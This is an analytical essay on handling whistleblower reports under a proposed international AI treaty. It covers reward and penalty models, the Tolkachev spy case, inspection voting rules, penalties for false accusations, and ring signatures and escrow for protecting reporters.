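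The experiment probably makes false reports look more dangerous than they would be for an inspectorate. Every report looked the same to the prosecutor, so liars didn't have to invent evidence and the prosecutor couldn't look for details that might expose them. Lying also carried no penalty. But the experiment may also make honest reporters look braver than they would be. The wage an employee risked was worth less than three euros, and an engineer who might go to prison would be much less willing to wait for confirmation before her protection began.

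### Rewards and the accuracy of courts

A penalty for false accusations is central to the model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017). An employee knows whether her firm broke the law and decides whether to report the firm. She receives a reward if a court convicts the firm and pays the penalty if it acquits. The court sometimes convicts an innocent firm or acquits a guilty one.

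Suppose the penalty for a report that doesn't lead to a conviction is 50, and the court convicts 80 percent of guilty firms and 10 percent of innocent ones. A true report is profitable on average if 80 percent of the reward exceeds 20 percent of the penalty, so the reward must be above 12.5. A false report is profitable on average only if 10 percent of the reward exceeds 90 percent of the penalty, so the reward must be above 450. Any reward between those figures gives people a reason to report honestly and leaves liars worse off.

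A less accurate court narrows the range of rewards that work. If it convicts 60 percent of guilty firms and 40 percent of innocent ones, the reward has to lie between about 33 and 75. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward programmes are not viable where courts are unreliable. Greater accuracy is the only change in their model that helps without making something else worse. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms but lets more guilty ones go, and if it is strict enough, honest employees stop reporting.

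Retaliation raises the reward needed to attract a true report. If a reporter expects to lose 40 through reprisals, the minimum reward rises from 12.5 to 62.5 with the accurate court and from about 33 to 100 with the inaccurate one.

In the model, too many accusations can also encourage wrongdoing. Suppose a convicted firm pays 100. If employees report only guilty firms, a firm that breaks the law expects to lose 80 with the accurate court, while a firm that obeys it loses nothing. If employees report every firm, an innocent firm also expects to lose 10, so obeying the law saves it only 70. Likewise, a government has less reason to keep a treaty if it expects planted accusations whether or not it complies.

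Evidence from the United States suggests that rewarding whistleblowers can work. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study of corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004 in which employees exposed 41 percent of cases in industries where rewards were available, such as health care, and 14 percent elsewhere. They also say that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes. The number of reports that are wrong for other reasons is harder to estimate. Mechtenberg and colleagues report that the American labour department's safety agency dismissed 56 percent of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but a dismissed case is not necessarily a false one.

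In the 10,000-site example, a reward that doubled true reports to 60 percent and false ones to 6 percent would leave the likelihood ratio at 10, so each report would be as believable as before. The inspectorate would hear of twice as many violations but also have to deal with twice as many false reports.

Buccirossi and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the Hamburg study for assuming that verdicts are immediate and that liars go unpunished. They suspect that more realistic assumptions would change its conclusions. Both objections apply to ordinary employment law, where an innocent firm can sue a lying employee, but they are weaker for a treaty, where the liar may be a foreign government.

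### An inspection can expose the person who reported

If inspectors go only where somebody has reported, a guilty government can infer from their arrival that somebody talked. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem for reports that nobody can verify and that may be malicious. In their model, a wrongdoer can threaten to punish a witness if the authorities intervene. The more closely intervention depends on the witness's report, the more precisely the wrongdoer can target the threat, and a witness who expects punishment stays silent. The authorities must therefore sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes not intervene after receiving one.

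To avoid revealing that someone reported a site, inspectors also need to visit enough unreported sites. Suppose a government with a hidden data centre thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has reported it. If inspectors visit every reported site and no others, the government can be certain after an inspection that someone did. If they visit 60 percent of reported sites and 20 percent of the rest, an inspection is three times as likely after a report. An inspection then raises the odds of a report from 3:7 to 9:7, or a 56 percent chance, which leaves real doubt. But if they visit 60 percent of reported sites and only 2 percent of the rest, an inspection is thirty times as likely after a report, and the government can be 93 percent sure.

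A few random inspections therefore provide little cover for a whistleblower. Visiting 20 percent of unreported sites would mean more than 1,900 extra inspections among 10,000 sites, which no inspectorate could afford. Among a hundred very large data centres, it would mean about twenty, which is feasible. The policy also leaves 40 percent of reported sites uninspected, which is hard to defend if the suspected project is dangerous. One compromise would be to wait a few weeks and inspect such a site during the next routine tour of several sites, so that the delay provides the cover.

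Promising the reporter anonymity is not a full substitute. Mechtenberg and colleagues note Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that a wrongdoer may be able to guess who spoke because so few people know about the wrong. If only six engineers knew about the cooling fault, a question about the pump would put all six under suspicion.

### Which assumptions fail between states

These models differ most from the treaty setting in the kind of liar they assume. Buccirossi and colleagues assume a liar who wants the reward and fears the penalty. A rival state that plants a report may want the inspection or the scandal, and it gets these before anyone reaches a verdict. If the report later proves false, any penalty falls on whoever delivered it. No combination of reward and penalty can separate honest reporters from a government that doesn't care about either.

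The models also assume a court or an investigation with a known error rate. That rate is hard to know for a treaty inspection, because the state controls the site and can clean it first, as the Soviet Union did with its biological laboratories before the 1991 visit. If inspectors find nothing, they can't tell whether the whistleblower lied or the state removed the evidence. A rule that paid or protected only people whose reports proved correct would therefore fail honest whistleblowers whose governments hid the evidence well.

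The models assume that a large enough reward can compensate a whistleblower for retaliation. But a reward is of little use to her in prison, and it may come too late for relatives the police have already arrested. The state may also identify her by reading her messages, in which case random inspections won't hide her identity.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's solution requires the authorities to commit in advance to a policy and follow it, even when that means inspecting a site that nobody has accused. Governments that vote on each challenge inspection can't easily do this. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, a council that needs consensus would have to approve inspections without evidence, purely to protect people who had reported other sites. Negotiators would do better to write a quota of random inspections into the treaty so that no vote is needed.

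The odds calculation still applies despite all these differences, because it depends only on the rates at which true and false reports arrive, not on why people lie. But a rival can change those rates on purpose, so an inspectorate can't rely on last year's figures.

### The volunteer the CIA kept turning away

These arguments give an official many reasons to doubt a report. The case of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, shows how much harm excessive doubt can do. He was a spy offering military secrets rather than a whistleblower reporting a treaty violation, but the CIA also had to judge a stranger it could not check.

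*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how Tolkachev approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977 and left a note on the chief's car seat asking for a confidential meeting. CIA headquarters decided not to reply. The note gave no name and no sign that the writer knew any secrets, and the KGB often sent false volunteers, known as dangles, to expose American officers and learn their methods. The CIA also had other operations under way in Moscow, and the new American administration was preparing for talks with the Soviet government.

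Tolkachev came back twice in February. In the later note he said he understood the fear of a provocation. His persistence impressed the Moscow chief, who asked permission to respond, but headquarters refused. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him. In December he got a letter to the embassy with two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. A new chief, Gardner Hathaway, urged a reply, and headquarters refused again in January 1978. The Soviet government had expelled an American official a week earlier, and the CIA had sent two officers home the previous year after their cases were compromised.

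Headquarters also judged that the pages were interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union. That standard had some logic, because the KGB would not want to give away a seriously damaging secret as bait, so such a secret would be much more likely to come from a real volunteer. But an inspectorate should not copy this test, because it would push honest reporters to prove themselves by handing over their country's most valuable lawful secrets. The inspectorate should instead look for details of the violation that a forger would be unlikely to know.

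Tolkachev described his position as a "vicious circle". He was afraid to identify himself on paper, and the Americans were afraid to contact someone they could not identify. In February 1978 he reduced the risk for both sides by giving Hathaway all but two digits of his telephone number and saying he would stand at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each with one of the missing digits. Hathaway's wife drove past and wrote them down. By then the Pentagon had happened to tell the CIA how much it wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics, and headquarters agreed to make contact. On 1 March Tolkachev handed over eleven more pages along with his name and address, and warned that he would give up if nobody answered this time.

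Headquarters still preferred a less risky check to a meeting. In August an officer left a dirty work mitten near Tolkachev's home with instructions for secret writing inside. The three letters he sent back in September convinced senior managers. The first meeting took place on 1 January 1979, almost two years after his approach at the petrol station.

That March, a military memorandum found that his information agreed with everything the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted messages. It described his documents on new weapons as "of incalculable value". Military officials later said he had saved them up to five years of research and development. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015), a review of a book about the case, calls him the CIA's most valuable asset of the time. The Soviet Union arrested him in 1985, after a former CIA officer betrayed him, and executed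 him the following year.

One success doesn't prove the CIA was wrong to be cautious in general. Some of the other strangers who approached its officers were dangles, and Royden thinks headquarters had good reasons to hesitate. Its mistake was to assume for so long that it had to choose between a risky contact and no reply at all. The bus stop and the secret letters were the kind of small check that makes sense even when a volunteer is probably a plant, and the CIA could have taken a similar step a year earlier.

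Tolkachev also made at least seven approaches, which few people would do. If the engineer's first report gets no answer, she may reasonably conclude that the inspectorate is incompetent or that her government controls it, and never write again. Officials would then not find out that they had rejected a true report, whereas everyone would hear about an inspection that found nothing. Over time, this would make officials too suspicious. The inspectorate could correct for this by giving a random sample of rejected reports a low-cost check each year, to estimate how many true ones it is missing.

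## Procedures and penalties that deter false reports without silencing honest ones

The CIA eventually tested Tolkachev in small steps, learning a little more from each at little risk to either side. An inspectorate could screen reports in a similar way with seven checks: secure intake, proof of access, authentication of documents, follow-up questions, quiet corroboration, a request for explanation and an inspection. If officials are careful, the accused government learns nothing from the first five. The request for explanation reveals the suspicion, so officials should do as much as they can before making it.

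### Five checks the accused government need not notice

Secure intake exposes few lies, but it preserves what later checks need. Officials should keep the engineer's exact words and an untouched copy of her file, and give her a code so she can return to answer questions anonymously. These records help officials spot duplicates in a flood of reports, but not a lie that is written only once. The main risk to her is that her employer could identify her from a log of her visit to the reporting site, or from a hidden mark unique to her copy of a document.

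*Article X* would have each state set up a domestic channel "interoperable" with the inspectorate's own. *Raising the Floor*, the Government Accountability Project's study of European whistleblower laws, warns that channels run in bad faith can alert wrongdoers to the evidence against them and give them time to discredit the reporter. A link that let a national office see reports made to the inspectorate would create the same danger, so reports should pass only from the domestic channel to the inspectorate.

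Officials then need to check whether the sender has been inside the site. They can ask about things an employee would know without copying anything, such as where the night shift eats, and compare the answers with notes from earlier inspections. This exposes cranks and forgers who have never been there, but not an employee who is lying or an honest one who is passing on someone else's forgeries. For an undeclared site, there may be no earlier notes. Every good answer also makes the sender easier to identify. If 400 people work at the site, 60 of them are allowed into a particular hall, and nine of those work nights, answers showing that the sender works nights in that hall narrow the search to nine people.

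To authenticate the documents, examiners would compare them with genuine papers from the same ministry or supplier, as the IAEA did with the Niger letters. They would catch a crude forgery but could miss a careful one, or a single false line in a real contract. Asking outsiders for help puts the engineer at risk, because a supplier asked to confirm one invoice learns that somebody has copied it and may tell the customer. Requesting a whole month of invoices from several suppliers takes more work but hides which invoice started the enquiry.

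Follow-up questions can separate what a source saw from what she heard. Officials should ask who gave her each page and what would show that she is wrong, and repeat some questions a few weeks later. A well-rehearsed liar may pass. Honest people often contradict themselves after a few weeks, so a changed detail is a reason to ask again, not to reject the report. Each exchange gives her government another chance to catch her, and officials must not send her to collect more evidence. Officials can also use these exchanges to help her. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Such advice could lead a mistaken person to withdraw before anyone is accused.

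The last of the quiet checks compares her claims with satellite images, power data and chip sales. It works well for large sites but badly for a few servers in a back room, and it cannot distinguish a forbidden project from a busy commercial one. It puts her at little risk as long as the inspectorate asks about a whole region or class of chips.

### Asking the accused government to explain

Asking the government for an explanation catches honest misunderstandings that no insider could have avoided, such as reporting an activity allowed by an exemption that only a few diplomats know about. It misses any violation the government is willing to lie about. It also puts the engineer in much more danger than the earlier checks, because her government can now start looking for her. The government can also start moving the chips.

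The time allowed for an answer therefore matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a state up to ten days to answer another member's doubts. According to the text on Canada's Justice Laws Website, the test ban treaty allows 48 hours to answer a direct question and 72 hours once somebody has requested an inspection. Ten days is ample time to remove 16 chips, but perhaps not to empty a hall of 20,000 and hide the traces. The inspectorate can reasonably question a state before inspecting a large site, but at a small site inspectors should wait to ask until they arrive.

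Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, studied disputes under the chemical and biological weapons conventions and concluded that formal requests are very public, and that states can misuse this publicity. They think it is easier to build confidence in private. They add that a state with secret evidence may be unable to share it, and that other states may not trust the evidence if it does. Asking privately would spare an innocent government some embarrassment and deny a rival the publicity it may have sought by planting the report.

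The inspectorate can protect the engineer by basing its question on something other than her file, such as the heat visible from space. Her government may complain that it cannot see the evidence against it, and European law gives that complaint some support. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives accused people a right to see their file. It also allows authorities to reveal a reporter's identity when the law requires this for an investigation or trial, normally after warning the reporter. An inspectorate does not need to disclose the engineer's report or identity, because her report only starts an enquiry. Any finding should rest on what inspectors measure at the site, all of which the government can see and dispute.

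Inspection settles most claims about large sites but can miss a violation that the state has cleaned up. The government may also infer from the inspectors' arrival that somebody talked. Two rules in the test ban treaty limit the harm a planted report does at this stage. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods. The inspected state then has 48 hours to comment on the inspectors' draft report and to identify information that is unrelated to the inspection and should not circulate.

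### The human rights filter and its 95 percent

Portnoy's model for screening is the European Commission of Human Rights. By 1970, the Commission had rejected about 95 percent of its more than 4,600 applications without asking the accused government to comment. It rejected about 150 more after governments replied. Of the 53 that remained, 39 raised the same issue. Only about 18 cases went on to the European Court of Human Rights or to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments.

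In these figures, only about one application in twenty required an answer from a government. That should reassure governments that a body can accept complaints from anyone without asking them to respond to every one.

But the Commission had to reject even true complaints if they were anonymous, arrived too late, or came from people who had not first tried their national courts. A treaty channel could not copy the rules on anonymity and national courts without exposing the whistleblowers it needs.

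A 95 percent rejection rate would also be a bad target. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, the inspectorate received 354 reports, of which 60 were true. Rejecting 95 percent would leave 18, so even officials who could always tell true reports from false ones would have to discard 42 true ones. If a rival then planted enough accusations to raise the total to 1,530, the same rate would leave about 76, enough to include all 60 true reports. The right rejection rate depends on how many false reports arrive, which nobody knows in advance. The inspectorate should decide how much evidence a report needs and let the rate vary.

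### The votes between a report and an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a member state can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW and its director-general cannot request one themselves, according to the American think tank FDD (2021). An insider's report can therefore lead to a challenge inspection only if a government sponsors it. The most willing sponsor will often be a rival of the accused state, which makes the report look like the rival's work.

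Once a state requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council vote for it within 96 hours.

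An abstention therefore makes a chemical inspection more likely to go ahead and a nuclear one less likely. Suppose a third of the members want an inspection, a third oppose it and a third abstain to avoid offending anyone. The chemical inspection proceeds and the nuclear one fails with 17 votes, whether the report is true or planted.

The fuller version of the draft superintelligence treaty requires consensus, while the version on the book's website requires a majority of the Executive Council. If the council had only two members, as it might at first, a majority would still mean both. Article X also does not stop the accused state from voting. In the treaty's favour, the council can act on analysis from the treaty's own information division, so an engineer's report would not need a sponsor.

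| Treaty | Rule | Effect on a planted report | Effect on a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Proceeds unless 31 of 41 members stop it | Leads to an inspection if a state sponsors it and it is not plainly absurd | Survives the accused state's friends, but needs a sponsor |
| Test ban | Needs 30 of 51 votes | Fails unless it convinces most members | Fails if too many members abstain, and an insider's word alone is not enough |
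| Draft AI treaty, majority version | Needs a majority, with at most 20 inspections a year in each country | May use up one of the 20 | Needs no sponsor, but fails if the cap is reached |
| Draft AI treaty, consensus version | Needs every member's agreement | The accused state can block it if it sits on the council | The accused state can block it if it sits on the council |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, is the most likely to get a true report checked but also the most likely to put an innocent state through a needless inspection. The choice of rule therefore depends on how much harm a needless inspection does. The convention reduces that harm by letting the inspected state protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to the treaty. In AI, counting chips and reading their serial numbers reveals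 fairly little, while finding out what the chips have been computing may reveal a great deal. A treaty could let inspectors count and identify chips unless a large majority objects, but require a vote in favour before they examine what the chips have computed. It is uncertain how the chemical rule would work under pressure, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

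### What a cap of 20 inspections does

A cap on inspections protects an innocent country from endless harassment, but it makes inspections scarce. If each report the council approves has a 25 percent chance of being true, 20 inspections will find about five violations. If better screening raises that chance to 67 percent, they will find about 13.

The limit of 20 inspections a year also gives a violator another use for planted reports. A government with one hidden data centre could arrange convincing accusations against 20 of its own lawful sites. Once inspectors had visited them all, the hidden site would be safe until the following year. The council can raise the limit by majority vote, but the violator's allies could block this. A safer design would reserve several of the 20 inspections for reports from people who have proved their access. The random inspections that protect reporters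 should not count towards the limit.

The two existing treaties also allow penalties for states that abuse the right to request inspections. Under the chemical convention, the council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. Under the test ban treaty, if the council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it may charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

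These penalties could deter a government that makes false accusations in its own name. They would not apply to a government that plants a report through an unwitting engineer and lets another state make the request, and they should not apply to the state that was deceived. Article X sets no penalty for either. It does make mistreating whistleblowers a violation of the treaty, and drafters could do the same for deliberately planting a report.

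### Penalties for the person who reports

Article 23(2) of the EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to provide for compensation of any damage this causes. Article 23(1) requires penalties for those who obstruct reporting, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a whistleblower's identity.

National laws punish knowingly false reports more consistently than retaliation. Transparency International's *EU member states need to enhance their whistleblower protection laws* compared 20 countries. All but one punish knowingly false reports, but only 12 punish every violation of the protection rules. In three countries, the penalty for lying is significantly higher than for some of those violations. Austria sets the same maximum fine for lying and retaliating, 20,000 euros, or 40,000 for a repeat offence, according to the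 law firm Morrison Foerster. But 20,000 euros may be half a year's pay for an employee and a trivial expense for a large company.

Vaguely defined offences are worse for honest reporters than high fines. In a 2024 review, available on EUmonitor, the European Commission found that several countries punish any breach or abuse of their whistleblower law. An engineer who reads such a law cannot tell whether an honest mistake would count as an abuse.

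Germany's offence of treasonous forgery, § 100a of the Criminal Code, is narrower. It applies to someone who tries to deceive a foreign power by passing on or publishing material they know is forged or factual claims they know are false. The material or claims must be of a kind that would matter to Germany's external security or foreign relations if they were true, and the act must create a danger of serious harm to either. The penalty is normally six months to five years in prison. A person who makes or obtains a forgery for this purpose can also be guilty.

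This would not apply to the deceived engineer in version 4 but might apply to the liar in version 5. But it has two gaps for a treaty. Someone who wants to deceive only the inspectorate may not be trying to deceive a foreign power. The offence also protects only Germany, so a German who framed another country would commit it only if the forgery endangered Germany too. A treaty would need its own offence, covering false accusations made to the inspectorate against any member.

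Some laws also punish recklessness. The *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* (New Zealand Legislation, 1999) covers both knowing and reckless falsehoods in documents prepared under the Act. That standard is reasonable for officials and companies, who can check the declarations they file about their own activities, but it would be unfair to an insider who has seen only one hall of a secret project.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has a milder sanction. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, and since 2020 it has been able to permanently bar people from seeking these rewards after three frivolous applications. People who are barred can still send in information.

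An inspectorate would do well to copy that distinction by refusing ever to pay a proven liar again but still reading that person's later reports. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the SEC's 2025 report to Congress drew attention to frivolous claims for awards. The same law firm advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, since an otherwise baseless complaint may contain one legitimate concern.

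### The case for punishing only knowing lies

Nobody appears to have measured whether penalties for false reports silence honest people. The nearest evidence concerns retaliation. Beri and Baker found that 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample suffered it, and that fear of it had been a reason not to report in more than 40 percent of cases. All of these people reported anyway, so the sample leaves out those whom fear stopped. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, says in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that fear of retaliation and lengthy procedures still undermine confidence in European reporting channels. Neither source separates fear of punishment for a false report from fear of losing one's job. The European Commission began a formal evaluation of the directive in 2025 (Nowers and Terracol, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, 2026).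 That evaluation could fill part of this gap by comparing countries that define false-reporting offences vaguely with those that define them narrowly.

Until then, the case has to rest on reasoning about who would be punished. Suppose inspectors confirm 80 percent of true reports and wrongly confirm 10 percent of false ones, and the sentence is five years.

- If the law punishes every report that inspectors cannot confirm, an honest reporter faces a 20 percent chance of prison, or one year on average. A liar faces four and a half years.
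- If a court must also find that the reporter knew the report was false, both numbers fall. Suppose it correctly finds this for 30 percent of the liars whose reports fail, and wrongly finds it for 2 percent of the honest people whose reports fail. The liar now expects about 16 months and the honest reporter about a week.

The narrower law keeps 30 percent of the threat to liars and removes 98 percent of the threat to honest people. That looks like a good trade-off, especially since the screening checks will stop many lies without punishing anybody. But the protection for honest people depends heavily on the court. If the accused government's own judges wrongly convict half of the honest people whose reports fail, an honest reporter's expected sentence is six months in prison. A neutral tribunal should therefore decide whether a reporter lied, and whoever accuses her of lying should have to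 prove it.

It is often hard to prove that someone knew a report was false, though drafts of a forgery, or payments or messages to the forger, can show it. Many liars would still escape punishment. But a law that punished people without such evidence would just as easily punish an engineer who was deceived into making a false report.

Careless accusers are a harder problem than liars, because an innocent state suffers just as much from them. They should lose any reward and, as Lothar Gawlik did, their protection against dismissal. But they should keep their immunity from espionage charges for evidence they honestly thought showed a violation. Otherwise, a British engineer could face a life sentence for spying because she had failed to check a delivery date, while an Austrian who lied to a whistleblower office would pay a fine.

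Reporters should also be able to correct or withdraw a report without penalty until inspectors set out. This would let a frightened liar retract a false report and encourage an honest person to admit doubts. The inspectorate should not close a case merely because the reporter withdraws, though, since her government may have found her and forced her to do so.

European governments have partly accepted that protection should depend on what a reporter believed, not on her motives. According to the Government Accountability Project, motive-based tests of "good faith" have almost disappeared from the general conditions for protection. But the European Commission found that several countries had kept good faith as an extra condition for immunity when a report breaks a secrecy rule, which is the immunity a treaty whistleblower would need most.

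### Proving membership without giving a name

Each answer in the access check makes the engineer easier to identify. A ring signature avoids part of this problem by proving that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced the method in 2001.

Each member needs a pair of keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use a public key to turn one number into another, but only the owner of the matching private key can reverse the step. A simplified example with three engineers works as follows:

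1. A formula turns the engineer's report into a target number, say 40.
2. She picks random inputs for her two colleagues and applies their public keys, which gives 73 and 55.
3. The three results must add up to a number that ends in 40. Hers must therefore be 12, since 73 + 55 + 12 = 140.
4. She uses her private key to find the input that her own public key turns into 12.
5. She sends the report with all three inputs. The inspectorate applies the three public keys, adds the results and sees that they fit.

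Only someone with one of the private keys could have completed step 4. The three inputs look equally random, so the inspectorate cannot tell whose key completed the sum. Real systems use very large numbers and a more complicated formula than addition, because a forger could solve a simple sum by trial and error.

A government that is hiding a data centre will not publish a list of the people who work there. The engineer could sign as one of the 5,000 licensed engineers in her country, but that would show only that she has a licence. Signing as one of nine people on the night shift would prove much more, but her government could question all nine. It could also add invented employees to any list it controls and give their keys to its intelligence service.

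With ordinary ring signatures, one person can send five reports that look like the work of five people. Linkable ring signatures reveal when the same key has signed twice, which would stop the inspectorate from counting one witness as several. But if the government orders its engineers to hand over their private keys, it can generally test each key against a linkable signature and find the reporter, which it could not do with an ordinary one.

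In any version, a valid signature shows only that someone used a member's key. The engineers in versions 4 and 5 work at the site, so both could sign their forgeries.

### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Some people would report a violation if they knew someone else was reporting it too. An escrow service takes a sealed report and releases it only when somebody else reports the same site. A project called Callisto has used this idea for reports of sexual assault.

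Cryptography can keep even the service from reading a report until a second report about the same site arrives. Suppose the key that opens reports about a site is 7, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each report comes with one point on that line. The first point might be (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through it, so it doesn't reveal the key. If the second report comes with the point (5, 22), only one line passes through both points, and it crosses the axis at 7.

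The escrow can match two reports only if both identify the site in the same way, which is difficult for a secret building without an official name. A more serious drawback is that a lone witness may wait forever for a second report. Suppose ten employees know about a violation and each decides independently whether to report it, with a 30 percent chance that at least one does. The chance that two or more report it is then less than 5 percent. Escrow would have to make each employee about three times as likely to report to bring the detection rate back to 30 percent.

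Escrow also gives the accused government a way to look for witnesses. It could file a report against its own hidden site. If inspectors then asked about that site, the government would have reason to think that its report had matched a genuine one. The inspectorate could make its questions less informative by also asking about sites that nobody had reported.

If the inspectorate opens an escrowed report only when a second one arrives, a forger can get false reports opened by sending two, or by giving the same forged folder to two honest engineers who each report it. Escrow should therefore be an option for people who would otherwise stay silent, and the inspectorate should be allowed to open a report after a set date even if it is still the only one.
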